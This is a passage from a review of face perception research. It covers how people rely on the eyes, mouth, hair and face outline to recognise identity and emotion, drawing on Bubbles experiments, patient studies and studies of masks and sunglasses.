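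When observers tried to recognise faces overlaid with speckle, the speckle affected their answers mainly where it fell around the eyes and eyebrows. A rectangle around these features took up 12.6 per cent of the picture but contained 75.4 per cent of the influential points for upright faces and 76.8 per cent for inverted ones. Yet observers needed 53 per cent more contrast to recognise the inverted faces. The correlation between their maps of influential points and the ideal observer's map was also 1.72 times higher for upright faces. Sekuler and colleagues conclude that people use the same region either way but extract information from it less efficiently when the face is upside down.

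Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, argued that such results do not rule out a deeper change. In Rossion's view, inversion stops people from perceiving several features at once, which makes it especially hard to judge how features that are far apart relate to each other.

A classification image is poorly suited to settling this, because it adds up the influence of each point separately and misses the effect of combinations of points. Sekuler and colleagues tried to estimate what it missed. Observers did slightly better than their classification images predicted, so something beyond the simple sum must have helped them. It helped about equally for upright and inverted faces, which weakens Rossion's objection but does not remove it, since the help may have come from different sources in the two cases.

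The experiment is less useful for explaining why people favour the eyes, because the two faces in each pair differed most around the eyes and eyebrows. An efficient observer would have concentrated there whatever their habits. In the Montreal experiment, the sides of the face were more informative than the eyes, so it is better evidence that people favour the eyes out of habit.

### Two faces, ten faces, 210 faces

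In *Recognizing famous people*, Butler, Blais and colleagues (2010) had observers name 210 celebrities through bubbles. With so many faces, observers had little chance to learn the quirks of particular pictures. They relied mainly on the eyes, at levels of detail from about 4 to 70 cycles per face, and used the mouth and nose only from about 9 to 18 cycles per face. Butler and colleagues compared these results with earlier Bubbles experiments on ten newly learned faces, in which the eyes were also useful but the mouth and finer detail mattered more than they did for celebrities. The use of small sets of faces therefore doesn't explain the importance of the eyes, though it probably explains some of the importance of the mouth.

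Another limitation is that the Montreal faces were in shades of grey, so participants could not use the colour of a person's eyes, lips or skin. Bubbles experiments have also tended to line up the faces so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in the same places. This removes most of the differences in how their features are spaced, so the maps cannot show how much people rely on spacing.

Recognising a person is also different from recognising a photograph. The students in the Montreal experiment saw the same 30 photographs throughout, while the UK viewers who sorted the Dutch presenters' photographs had the harder task of recognising strangers in very different pictures. Experiments that repeat the same few photographs don't show whether people would use the eyes in the same way for that harder task.

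Vinette and colleagues add that their students always knew when and where a face would appear, and that it would be one of ten. But someone who unexpectedly meets a friend in a crowd first has to notice the face, and may take in its age, sex and expression before working out whose it is.

### Better recognisers use the eyes more

Royer and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who are better at recognising faces make more use of the eyes. Côté, Lamontagne and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Eyes*, found the same in 97 people, who took two standard tests of face recognition ability and then matched the identities of faces shown through bubbles.

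People with higher ability needed to see much less of the face to reach 75 per cent correct (a correlation of −0.58). They also relied more on the eye region, but this relationship was weaker (0.27). Squaring these correlations shows that ability accounts for about a third of the differences in how much of the face people needed, but only about 7 per cent of the differences in how much they relied on the eyes. Most of what makes someone good at recognising faces must therefore come from other things, perhaps how well they remember faces or combine what they see.

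The same people also judged whether faces were male or female. Better recognisers again tended to need less of the face (−0.26) and to use the eyes more (0.25). So they seem to make better use of the eyes in general, not only when identifying someone.

These correlations cannot show that using the eyes makes people better at recognising faces. Good recognisers may use the eyes more because they can get more information from them. Faghel-Soubeyrand and colleagues made people better at judging the sex of a face by inducing them to use one particular eye, which is better evidence of a cause. A similar experiment on identity would be more informative than another correlation.

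### A patient who relied on the mouth

Brain damage can show what happens when someone stops using other people's eyes to recognise them. Caldara, Schyns and colleagues (2005), in *Does Prosopagnosia Take the Eyes Out of Face Representations?*, tested a woman known as PS, who developed prosopagnosia after a head injury in the early 1990s. She recognises objects normally and judges expressions fairly well. But when she saw pictures of 60 famous people she knew of, she found only 14 familiar and could identify just four.

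PS took three hours to learn to name ten faces, compared with about ten minutes for people without brain damage. She then had to name the faces when they were visible only through bubbles. She needed 157 bubbles on average to get 75 per cent right, and 116 in her best session, while seven other people needed an average of 38. She relied on the mouth and the outline of the face and made very little use of the eyes, whereas the others relied on the eyes and, to a lesser extent, the mouth.

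Caldara and colleagues considered several explanations. PS might have had trouble seeing fine detail, which is plentiful around the eyes, but she used fine detail in the mouth without difficulty. She might have lost the ability to read any social information from the eyes, but she still judged expressions fairly well. She might have learned to avoid people's eyes so that she wouldn't stare while working out who they were, but she seemed to make normal eye contact, and during the experiment she mentioned eyes and eyebrows, among other features.

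Their preferred explanation is that the eye region is unusually complex. Eyebrows, eyelids and irises lie close together, and as people get to know a face, they learn to perceive how these parts relate to one another. PS's injury may have damaged that ability.

The evidence against PS avoiding the eyes is weaker than it seems. *Seeing the eyes in acquired prosopagnosia* (Pancaroglu, Hills and colleagues, 2016) cites two eye-tracking studies in which she looked at the mouth more and the eyes less than other people did. This may explain part of the result, although she may have started looking at faces this way because the eyes had stopped being useful to her.

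Pancaroglu and colleagues also tested whether other patients have the same problem. Eleven people with prosopagnosia from brain damage saw three pictures of a face and had to find the one that differed, for example by having eyes closer together or fatter lips. Six patients had damage that included the occipitotemporal region, towards the back of the underside of the brain. The other five had damage only further forward, in the anterior temporal lobe. Being worse at noticing changes to the eyes than to the mouth was more typical of the group of six. This weakness was clearer when patients had to watch for changes anywhere in the face than when they knew which kind to expect.

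Eight of the patients did a separate memory test while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Most looked at the eyes more than the mouth, as healthy people do, so a failure to look at the eyes cannot explain their trouble recognising faces. PS's reliance on the mouth seems to reflect damage to a particular part of the brain, and may not be typical of prosopagnosia.

### When the head turns

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who both learned and recognised faces from the front. Royer, Blais and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient visual information for unfamiliar face matching despite viewpoint variations*, used Bubbles to study how people match strangers' faces seen from two different angles, and looked for the features that efficient matchers used more than inefficient ones did.

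The features that separated good matchers from poor ones were the lower left part of the nose and the centre of the mouth. The advantage of the eyes therefore does not always hold when the viewpoint changes, at least with strangers. The eyes may still have helped, because this analysis would miss any feature that both groups used equally well. As the faces became more familiar, people relied less on the nose and mouth, and the eye region became more useful.

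Familiarity may partly explain why people rely on the eyes. Caldara and colleagues describe an experiment by O'Donnell and Bruce in which two faces differed only in the hair, the jaw, the eyes or the mouth. When the difference was in the eyes, people were right more than 90 per cent of the time with familiar faces but did worse than chance with unfamiliar ones. Familiarity made no difference for the other features. The students in Montreal had also come to know their ten faces extremely well. But familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the eyes also had the most influence in Kuuramo and Kurki's experiment, where the faces were random blends that nobody could have known.

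*The view tolerance of human identity recognition depends on horizontal face information* tests recognition by removing lines that run in certain directions instead of covering features. Eyebrows, eyelids and the line between the lips are mostly horizontal, while the sides of the nose and face are mostly vertical. Twenty-two people learned a set of laser-scanned faces from several angles. They then tried to tell these faces from new ones in pictures that contained only lines close to one direction. The pictures showed the faces from seven angles, from 75 degrees left to 75 degrees right.

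People did best with horizontal or nearly horizontal lines whichever way the face was turned, although the advantage was smaller near profile. The study compared people with two simple programs that matched pictures point by point. The first, which only had to match faces seen from the same angle, did best with horizontal lines when faces looked straight ahead, but relied more on vertical lines as the faces turned to the side. The second had to match each face with views of it from different angles, and it did best with horizontal lines throughout.

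For front views, people's results were closer to the first program's than to the second's. For faces turned 50 degrees or more, they resembled only the second program's. So when people see a face from the side, they keep using the lines that remain useful when the person turns their head, rather than switching to the ones that would be most informative in that particular picture.

This may explain the habit in the Montreal experiment. A strategy that is second best for one set of photographs can still work well for recognising people who move about. The filters removed lines from the whole face, so the study does not show which features supplied the useful lines. The eyes and eyebrows are a likely source, because Pancaroglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which horizontal contours around the eyes were the most reliable predictor of how well people identified faces.

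## When do hair and face outline matter more than eyes, nose and mouth?

Hair and face outline are most useful for recognising strangers, and mainly when both look the same from one picture to the next. The eyes, nose and mouth are usually more useful for recognising someone familiar.

### Half a face at a time

Ellis, Shepherd and Davies (1979), in *Identification of familiar and unfamiliar faces from internal and external features*, masked photographs of 30 famous men to show either the inner half, with the eyes, nose and mouth, or the outer half, with the hair and outline. One group of 23 students tried to name the men from their whole faces, and two more groups of 23 tried to name them from the inner half of some faces and the outer half of others. On average, students identified about 80 per cent of the men from whole faces, 50 per cent from inner halves and 30 per cent from outer halves.

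Results varied widely between the men. Sixteen of 23 students identified Frank Sinatra from his inner features, and nobody did from his hair and outline. For the politician David Steel, one student succeeded with the inner features and 15 with the outer ones. The outer features worked at least as well as the inner ones for a third of the men. Ellis and colleagues used only one photograph of each man, so some of these exceptions may be due to the particular photograph.

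The next experiment used strangers' faces. Fifty-four people from Aberdeen studied 15 whole faces and, 15 minutes later, tried to pick them out among 15 new ones. In this test, some people saw whole faces, some saw only the inner parts and some saw only the outer parts. Another 48 people did the same with the celebrities' faces. The scores below run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect recognition.

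| Visible in the test | Strangers | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Inner half | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Outer half | 0.73 | 0.83 |

People recognised celebrities as well from the inner half of the face as from the whole face. They recognised strangers about equally well from either half, so this experiment doesn't show that people rely on a stranger's hair more than on the eyes, nose and mouth. Someone who recognises Sinatra while studying the faces can remember his name, and then only has to identify him again from half a face. For celebrities, the third experiment may therefore partly repeat the first.

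The evidence that external features are better for recognizing strangers comes mostly from matching tasks. Toseeb, Keeble and Bryant (2012) review several of these in *The Significance of Hair for Face Recognition*. In 1985, Andrew Young and colleagues found that people matched faces on their internal features faster when they knew the person, though speed doesn't by itself show that they made fewer mistakes. In 1999, Vicki Bruce and colleagues found that people matched strangers more accurately from external features than from internal ones. Bonner, Burton and Bruce found the same in 2003, but after three days of learning the faces, people did equally well with both.

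The change seems gradual. *Exploring levels of face familiarity by using an indirect face-matching measure* (Clutterbuck and Johnston, 2002) compared very familiar, moderately familiar and unfamiliar faces. People matched internal features fastest for very familiar faces and slowest for unfamiliar ones. Familiarity had much less effect on how fast they matched external features.

### Clinton's features and Gore's hair

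In 1996, Pawan Sinha and Tomaso Poggio published a picture that combined Bill Clinton's internal facial features with the hair and other external features of his vice-president, Al Gore. At a glance, the result looks very much like Gore.

The picture shows that people don't always recognise well-known faces by their internal features. It doesn't contradict the average result from Aberdeen, because Ellis and colleagues never combined one person's internal features with another's external features. A single picture also can't show how often external features would outweigh internal ones. Clinton and Gore may have had unusually similar internal features, and Gore's hair may have been unusually distinctive, as David Steel's perhaps was. The picture also can't separate the effect of the hair from that of the head's outline. To measure the effect, researchers would need to combine the features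 of many pairs of people, both ways, and count whom viewers named after a short look and after a long one.

The illusion may arise partly because hair changes how the features it frames look. Toseeb and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment by Andrews and colleagues. The brain's fusiform face area responds less when the same face appears repeatedly, but in this experiment its response stayed higher if either the internal or the external features changed. This suggests that the area processes the two together, although it doesn't show how much each contributes to identifying someone.

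### Does hair help, or does a change of hair hurt?

Toseeb and colleagues noticed that people in many memory experiments had studied whole faces and then seen faces without hair, so a fall in accuracy could be due to the missing hair or simply to the change. To separate these explanations, they photographed 24 South Asian women with their hair showing and again in a headscarf, and cropped the headscarf photographs to leave only the face. The 112 observers each studied 12 faces for six seconds per face, did a word search for two minutes, and then tried to tell those faces from 12 new ones.

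These are the average recognition scores (d′, where 0 means guessing), combined from the separate figures for South Asian and white men and women:

| Studied | Tested | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| With hair | With hair | 2.2 |
| Cropped | Cropped | 2.1 |
| With hair | Cropped | 1.1 |
| Cropped | With hair | 0.5 |
| In a headscarf | Cropped | 1.4 |
| Cropped | In a headscarf | 0.5 |

Observers did about equally well with and without hair as long as the faces didn't change. Adding or removing hair cut their scores by half or more. Adding it lowered scores further than removing it did, perhaps because people find it hard to ignore something new around a face they have learned.

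Toseeb and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers had often mistaken the effect of a change in appearance for the value of hair itself. They are probably right about some experiments, but their own has two weaknesses. When nothing changed, observers saw the same photograph twice, so they could recognise the picture without necessarily recognising the person. The cropped faces also came from the headscarf photographs, so switching between hair and no hair meant switching photographs too. This may partly explain why removing the hair seemed to harm recognition more than removing the headscarf did.

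The result also depends on which other faces an observer sees. In this experiment, everyone saw faces with and without hair, which may have encouraged them to focus on the features that were always visible. When Toseeb and colleagues repeated it with separate groups, each seeing only one kind of face, the group that saw hair did slightly but significantly better. Lewin and Herlitz had found a difference in the same direction.

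### Why the results for strangers disagree

The difference between memory and matching cannot explain all the disagreements. Estudillo and Bindemann (2014), in *Generalization across view in face memory and face matching*, asked 20 students to match strangers' faces from pairs of different photographs, sometimes with one face in profile. The students were more accurate with whole faces than with internal features alone, whether or not the view changed. The photographs in each pair were either both whole or both cropped, so the kind of mismatch that Toseeb and colleagues worried about cannot explain why hair and outline helped.

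However, the two photographs of each person were deliberately similar, and their hair probably looked much the same in both. Kramer, Manesi and colleagues (2017), in *Familiarity and within-person facial variability*, used the sorting task that Burton describes, with photographs that differed much more, again of two Dutch celebrities. Sixty students in the Netherlands knew both women, and 60 in the UK knew neither. Each student sorted whole faces, internal features or external features.

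The UK students scored a d′ of 2.10 with whole faces, 1.93 with internal features and 0.77 with external features. The Dutch students did better overall but showed the same pattern, with scores of 5.59, 5.24 and 1.80. The result for strangers surprised Kramer and colleagues, so they repeated the experiment with two British male celebrities and new students. Students who didn't know the men again did far better with internal features (4.14) than with external ones (1.34).

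How useful a stranger's hair is for identifying them seems to depend mainly on whether it stays the same. It is much more useful when two photographs come from similar occasions than when they were taken in different years with different hairstyles. Patterson and Baddeley found in 1977 that giving men different hair or wigs between study and test made them harder to recognise. No single experiment has varied the task, the photographs and the hairstyle separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

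### Hair and the own-race bias

People tend to recognise unfamiliar faces of their own race better than those of other races, which psychologists call the own-race bias. Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, tested whether this bias depends on hair and face outline. They worked in Malaysia, where Malay, Chinese and Indian people live alongside one another.

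In the first experiment, 94 students studied and then tried to recognise Malay, Chinese, Indian and white faces. The students were Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians, and British exchange students. The photographs were cropped to an oval that removed the hair and ears. Each person's expression changed between the two photographs, from smiling to neutral or the reverse, so students could not simply match pictures. Students recognised faces of their own race better in many, but not all, of the comparisons. The bias was weaker among Indian students, and every group did fairly well with the Indian faces, which turned out to be more distinctive than the others.

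Another 91 students then did the same task with the hair and outline visible, and the bias was no longer significant. Seeing these features mainly helped students recognise faces of other races. Chinese students, for example, became better at recognising Malay and white faces but not Chinese ones. Wong and colleagues infer that people rely more on external features when recognising faces of other races and more on internal features for faces of their own.

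Toseeb and colleagues had found a hint of the same effect. Their South Asian and white observers recognised the South Asian women about equally well when nothing changed, but when the women's hair was added or removed, the white observers did much worse (a difference in d′ of 0.92).

This looks like a broader effect of familiarity, in which people learn to use the internal features of a whole group's faces. But students who reported more contact with another race did not reliably show a smaller bias. Wong and colleagues suggest that childhood contact may matter more, but their questionnaire did not measure it separately.

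Visible hair may also hide the bias without removing its cause. An observer who can't tell the faces apart can still recognise a person by their hair if it is the same in both photographs. Showing hair doesn't always remove the bias, either. In *You Look Familiar*, Malaysian Chinese students recognised East Asian and white faces equally well but African faces less well. Wong and colleagues note that the hair was visible in those pictures.

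### Changing the hair and tracking the eyes

In *The modulatory effects of facial cues and familiarity in face recognition*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed people's hair while keeping their internal features almost the same. In photographs of 12 Chinese celebrities and 12 strangers, they turned the black hair blond with editing software and used an AI image generator to produce new hairstyles, such as long hair in place of short. In a preliminary test, people could not reliably tell the generated pictures from real photographs.

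In a matching task, 31 adults decided whether two faces showed the same person. They were right about 94 per cent of the time, and differences in hair did not significantly affect their accuracy. But they took longer when the hairstyle or hair colour differed, and a difference in colour slowed them more with strangers than with celebrities.

In a memory task, 34 adults looked at one face for ten seconds. After a short break they saw it again next to a second picture, which showed a different person, the same person with a new hairstyle, or the same person with a new hair colour. They then said how many of the two pictures showed the person they had studied. With celebrities, accuracy was similar in all three cases. With strangers, it was lower when the hairstyle had changed than in the other two cases. (One sentence in the results has people doing better with strangers than with celebrities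 after a change of hairstyle, but the paper's statistical model and conclusions point the other way.)

Eye tracking showed that in both tasks people spent most time looking at the eyes, nose and mouth, whether or not they knew the person. They looked at the hair more than at the cheeks and chin while memorising a celebrity, but less while memorising a stranger. This doesn't fit the idea that people study a stranger's hair because they depend on it, or an earlier eye-tracking study which found that people looked more at external features when learning new faces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people already know a celebrity's internal features and so have time to look elsewhere. Their participants may also have realised that hair was a poor guide in this task and deliberately studied strangers' internal features.

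During the test, people spent the largest share of their time on the second picture when it showed a new hairstyle, less when it showed a new hair colour, and least when it showed a different person. They looked back and forth less often for a new colour than for a new hairstyle or a different person. People seem to have needed to check more when familiar features appeared under unfamiliar hair.

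The experiment probably understates how much a change of hair impairs recognition in daily life. The pictures were edited copies in which the eyes, nose and mouth hardly changed, so a careful observer could match them by comparing image details. When someone comes back with a new haircut, the lighting, expression and angle have usually changed too.

### Why would people come to rely on internal features?

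The usual explanation is that people cut, dye and cover their hair, while the shape and position of their eyes, nose and mouth change much less. Someone who sees a friend many times gradually learns which parts of the face stay the same. Kramer and colleagues' results fit this well, since external features were a poor guide to identity across varied photographs, even for people who knew the celebrities.

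A study by Megreya and Bindemann, which Toseeb and colleagues describe, also supports the explanation. British observers matched strangers better from external features, but Egyptian observers did better with internal ones, perhaps because they often meet women in headscarves. This suggests that people learn how useful hair is in general, as well as how useful it is for recognising a particular friend. *The importance of internal facial features in learning new faces* (Longmore, Liu and Young, 2015) found an advantage for internal features when people had studied only one photograph of a face and had to recognise it from other views. They could not have learned from one photograph that the person's hair changes, so what they had learned about hair in general would help to explain the result.

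Ellis and colleagues suggested instead that people may learn the eyes and mouth better simply because they look at them so much to work out what others feel and mean. Both explanations predict that internal features become more useful as a face becomes familiar, so the shift alone doesn't show which is right.

In *The development of differential use of inner and outer face features*, children aged 4 to 10 judged whether partly hidden faces belonged to their schoolmates. The younger ones did better with external features, and the adult pattern of doing better with internal features appeared only after the age of nine. The younger children had already seen these schoolmates' hair change and watched their expressions, so familiarity with a person may not be enough to produce the adult pattern without years of practice with faces in general. The age is disputed, since Bonner and Burton reported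 in 2004 that children between 7 and 11 already did better with the internal features of familiar faces.

"Internal" and "external" may also be the wrong categories. In *Sensitivity to feature displacement in familiar and unfamiliar faces*, Brooks and Kemp measured how far the eyes, nose, mouth or ears had to move before people noticed, and found no clear division between internal and external features.

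A direct test would be to teach new faces to two groups. One group would meet people with expressive faces whose hair never changed, and the other would see neutral faces with different hair each time. If the first group came to favour the internal features as strongly as the second, unreliable hair could not be the main reason for that preference.

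## Which parts of the face show an emotion?

People tell most emotions apart mainly by the mouth, although they recognise a person mainly by the eyes. Fear is the clearest exception, because people detect it mostly from wide-open eyes. Most of the evidence concerns six "basic" emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise.

Which part of the face is most useful also depends on which emotions an observer has to tell apart. Frightened and surprised faces both have raised eyebrows and eyelids, so the eyes don't help much in telling them apart, but either face is easy to tell from a happy one. The Glasgow students who only had to say whether a face was expressive hardly used the eyes, and in their task every expressive face was happy. Schyns, Petro and Smith analysed a harder task, with seven possible answers, in *Transmission of Facial Expressions of Emotion Co-Evolved with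 Their Efficient Decoding* (2009). People doing that task used the eyes as well as the mouth to recognise happiness.

### Mouth against eyes

Blais, Roy and colleagues (2012), in *The eyes are not the window to basic emotions*, used Bubbles to find which features help most across a range of expressions. Ten actors showed the six basic emotions, pain and a neutral face. Forty-one people saw still photographs, and 59 others saw half-second films of a neutral face changing into one of the expressions. Each person completed 4,000 trials. Blais and colleagues kept accuracy at 56 per cent, halfway between guessing among eight answers and a perfect score.

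Blais and colleagues added together the maps for all eight expressions and kept the 5 per cent of points most closely linked to correct answers. They then divided each feature's share of these points by the feature's size. Suppose the mouth held 40 per cent of the points and the eyes 5 per cent, but the mouth was twice as large. The mouth would then count as four times as important, since 40/2 is four times 5. In the actual results, the mouth was 8.56 times as important as the eyes for still faces and 15.51 times for moving ones.

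The exact ratios depend on the choice of 5 per cent and on counting the eyebrows separately from the eyes, but the order of the two features is much more reliable. Blais and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of 20 participants, and the mouth ranked higher in every group for still faces and in 99.6 per cent of groups for films. It also ranked higher when they reanalysed an earlier experiment that used different photographs.

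In the films, the mouth became useful after about 100 milliseconds, the left eye and the eyebrows after about 234, and the frown lines and the creases between nose and mouth after about 368. Except for a short period around 300 milliseconds, the mouth remained the most useful feature, even when Blais and colleagues counted the eyes, eyebrows and frown lines as one region.

The pictures partly explain this. An ideal observer given the still faces also favoured the mouth, but only by a factor of 3.08, so people used the eyes less than it did. When the Montreal students named people, they used the eyes more than the ideal observer for that task did. People therefore seem to have different habits for judging emotion and identity, and neither habit simply follows what differs most between the pictures.

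Blais and colleagues suggest that people learn to rely on the mouth by watching faces move. In their films, movement varied far more between expressions in the mouth than in any other region. People might apply what they have learned from moving faces to photographs. Alternatively, they may be unable to process the whole face thoroughly and so concentrate on the most informative part. Blais and colleagues call both ideas speculative. The higher ratio for films doesn't settle the question, because the researchers ran the ideal observer only on still faces, and a moving mouth may offer more information than a still one.

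The result may seem odd, since people look at the eyes so much. In *Diagnostic Features of Emotional Expressions Are Processed Preferentially*, Scheller, Büchel and Gamer (2012) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they viewed fearful, happy and neutral faces. People looked at the eyes much longer than at any other region, but looked at the mouth more when the face was happy. The pattern was the same when they only had to judge whether the face was male or female. Blais and colleagues point out that the eyes are small and may need sharp central vision, while the mouth is large enough to make out in peripheral vision. Someone looking at the eyes can therefore use information from the mouth too.

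### Emotion by emotion

Combining the results for all the expressions hides the differences between them. Smith, Cottrell and colleagues (2005), in *Transmitting and Decoding Facial Expressions*, mapped each expression separately. They used photographs of ten people, each posing the six basic emotions and a neutral face. They adjusted the number of bubbles for each expression so that observers got 75 per cent right on all seven. Blais and colleagues reanalysed this experiment, and Schyns, Petro and Smith later added data from three more observers, for a total of 17.

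Smith and colleagues reasoned that if faces evolved to send clear signals, different expressions should use different parts of the face. The pooled maps fit that prediction fairly well. The average correlation between the maps for two expressions was only 0.23 for people and 0.24 for an ideal observer, where 1 would mean identical maps. The true overlap is probably smaller, because the calculation compares only locations, so a wide-open eye and a frowning one count as the same. But the low correlation is weak evidence about evolution. Jack and Schyns (2015) describe the six standard expressions as a small set derived from theory, and any set of poses that people can easily tell apart is likely to use different parts of the face.

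Three of the observers also wore electrodes on their scalps. For every expression, the brain first responded to fine detail around the eyes, about 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The response then spread to more of the face, and by 180 to 200 milliseconds it had narrowed to the features that identified the expression, such as the corners of the nose in disgust. The brain may therefore process the eyes first even when the mouth identifies the expression, although this evidence comes from only three people.

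In *Mapping the emotional face*, Wegrzyn, Vogt and colleagues (2017) covered faces with 48 tiles and removed one every second until the viewer recognised the expression. Ninety-four students chose from a list of seven expressions. A tile scored highly if it tended to be visible on trials that ended quickly with a correct answer. Students sometimes recognised an expression, especially happiness, from only one or two tiles.

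The table compares these results with a 1979 study in which John Bassili covered the top or bottom half of the face. It uses the summary of his study in *Masked emotions* (Blazhenkova, Dogerlioglu-Demir and Booth, 2022).

| Emotion | Features used through bubbles | More useful half, tiles | More useful half, Bassili | On balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Smiling mouth, eyes | Lower | Lower | Lower face |
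| Disgust | Wrinkles around the nose, mouth | Lower | Lower | Lower face |
| Surprise | Open mouth | Both | Lower | Mostly lower face |
| Fear | Wide-open eyes | Upper | Upper | Upper face |
| Anger | Frowning eyes, corners of the nose | Upper | Both | Disputed |
| Sadness | Eyebrows, corners of the mouth | Upper | Upper | Disputed |

Wegrzyn and colleagues also compared their tiles with the Facial Action Coding System, which catalogues the movements each facial muscle produces. The most useful tiles usually lay over the muscles that make the expression. Raised upper eyelids mattered most for fear, and tightened eyelids for anger.

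Wegrzyn and colleagues' results are less certain for anger and sadness than for the other expressions. Only one woman and one man posed for the pictures, both always with their mouths open. Students recognised the man's anger poorly, and sadness was the hardest expression to recognise. The researchers warn that these two expressions may not have been typical, and ask for the study to be repeated with new faces.

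Blazhenkova and colleagues cite work by Bombari and others which found that people recognise happiness from a single feature but sadness from the relation between features. If so, covering either half of a sad face should make the sadness somewhat harder to recognise, and which half matters more could vary with the person posing. Researchers also disagree about what older evidence shows. Blazhenkova and colleagues cite Bassili for the importance of the upper face in sadness, while a 2020 paper on masks by the psychologist Claus-Christian Carbon cites the same study for the importance of the mouth.

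In a Duchenne smile, the muscle around the eye contracts as well as the one that pulls up the corners of the mouth, so an observer can recognise the smile from the eyes alone. Two experiments could therefore produce different results for happiness just because the people posing in one smiled more broadly.

### A patient who did not look at the eyes

Better evidence that people need the eyes to recognise fear comes from a woman known as SM. A rare disease has destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She knows what fear is and can describe when people feel it, but she has great difficulty recognising it in photographs of faces.

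*A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues, 2005) tested why SM has difficulty recognising fear in faces. Over about 3,000 trials, SM and ten other people judged whether faces seen through bubbles were fearful or happy. The others used fine detail around the eyes to recognise fear. SM did not, though she used the mouth as effectively as they did. When she looked at whole faces, she did not spontaneously look at the eyes.

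Adolphs and colleagues then told SM to look at the eyes, and her recognition of fear became normal. She could evidently interpret wide-open eyes once she looked at them. But the improvement depended on the instruction, and BioEd Online reported that she needed constant reminding.

Because the researchers changed where SM looked, this is good evidence of a cause. It also suggests that the amygdala helps direct attention to useful features, and may not store what fear looks like. SM used the eyes normally when judging whether a face was male or female, so her difficulty isn't with eyes in general. It isn't limited to fear either, since she also gave unusual ratings to angry and surprised faces, whose eyes can be wide open too.

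Generalising from SM to other patients is risky. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. DR, another patient with amygdala damage, had trouble recognising fear in voices too, which a failure to look at people's eyes can't explain.

### Which emotions do masks and sunglasses confuse?

When a mask or sunglasses hide part of an expression, people's mistakes follow a pattern. In *Wearing Face Masks Strongly Confuses Counterparts in Reading Emotions*, Carbon (2020) showed 41 people photographs of 12 faces, with and without a digitally added mask. Each face appeared with a neutral expression and with five of the basic emotions (all except surprise), and participants labelled each photograph as one of these six expressions.

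People identified the expressions on unmasked faces correctly 89.5 per cent of the time. When the faces were masked, they did worse on every expression except fear and neutral. They mistook disgust for anger in nearly 38 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent without masks. They also often judged happy, sad and angry faces to be neutral.

The confusion between disgust and anger makes sense because people lower their eyebrows in both. When the mouth and the wrinkles around the nose are covered, an observer has little besides the lowered brow to judge by. The observer may then misread intent as well, and think that someone who dislikes the smell of a room is about to start an argument.

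In *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2022) also tested sunglasses and included surprise among the possible answers. Thirty-nine people judged photographs of 12 Korean models. Someone guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

| Expression | Nothing covered | Sunglasses | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 92% | 97% | 84% |
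| Surprise | 93% | 90% | 61% |
| Neutral | 91% | 95% | 90% |
| Sadness | 64% | 48% | 32% |
| Anger | 62% | 53% | 42% |
| Disgust | 56% | 52% | 34% |
| Fear | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| All seven | 68% | 64% | 51% |

Masks made every emotion except fear harder to recognize than sunglasses did. Kim, Seong and colleagues had expected sunglasses to be a particular problem, because earlier research suggested that East Asians rely more on the eyes than Westerners do. Their results suggest that Koreans, too, get most of their information about basic emotions from the mouth.

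When a mask covered the face, people mistook sadness for disgust 21 per cent of the time. They mistook disgust for sadness 25 per cent of the time and for anger 24 per cent. Sunglasses led to some of the same mistakes, with people mistaking anger for disgust 25 per cent of the time. By contrast, people judged 29 per cent of masked surprised faces to be neutral but hardly ever judged neutral faces to be surprised. People seem to choose "neutral" when they can't see anything happening in the face.

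People recognised happiness slightly better in faces wearing sunglasses than in uncovered faces. Kim, Seong and colleagues suggest that seeing the eyes had distracted people from the mouth. This is possible, but the gain was only five percentage points and was one of many comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

The results for fear differ from Carbon's mostly because the lists of answers differed. Carbon's participants could not answer "surprised", so wide-open eyes pointed to fear, and they were almost always right with or without a mask. With scores that high, any harm from masks would be hard to detect, and people did feel less confident about fearful faces in masks. In the Korean experiment, people called 65 per cent of uncovered fearful faces surprised. They correctly identified 15 per cent, about as many as they would have by guessing. Covering the eyes lowered the score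 to 10 per cent, which is very weak evidence about where people see fear. Neither experiment shows whether people can tell fear from surprise by the eyes.

Masks and sunglasses both impaired recognition of sadness and anger, and masks did so more for each emotion. This fits the idea that people combine features from both halves of the face. But Noyes and colleagues found that, among British observers, sunglasses impaired recognition of sadness more than masks did, and the two hardly differed for anger. Differences in face models, observers and procedures could all explain the conflicting results, and Kim, Seong and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of culture from the effects of these other differences.

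Besides hiding the mouth, a mask might affect judgements of emotion by suggesting illness or danger. Blazhenkova and colleagues describe a study by Marini and others in which people recognised happiness, sadness and fear about as well through transparent masks as on bare faces. Opaque masks therefore seem to make emotions harder to recognise mainly by hiding the mouth.

### What does an expression signal?

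In all of these experiments, an answer counts as correct if it matches the label on the photograph. Whether the label is any guide to what people feel when they make such a face is a separate and much older argument.

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, built on Charles Darwin's view that facial expressions evolved. He showed photographs of expressions to people in different cultures and found that they largely agreed on which emotion each one showed. He concluded that six basic emotions exist everywhere and that each has its own expression. *When You're Smiling* explains that this approach assumes every emotion has a typical face and attributes departures from it to other influences, such as "display rules", which are social conventions about when to show or hide a feeling.

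Alan Fridlund, another American psychologist, argued in the 1990s that expressions are tools for influencing other people and need not reveal a feeling. On this view, a scowl is a warning that the person may attack unless the other backs down, and a sad face is a request for help. In one experiment, Fridlund had people watch a pleasant film alone, with a friend, or alone while believing that a friend was watching it elsewhere. Those who had a friend watching, or thought they did, smiled more but did not report feeling happier.

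A supporter of Ekman can answer that display rules also apply to imagined company. But if display rules can explain any mismatch between face and feeling, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Fridlund's account has a similar weakness. People smile and grimace when they are alone, and to explain this Fridlund has to assume that they have an audience in mind.

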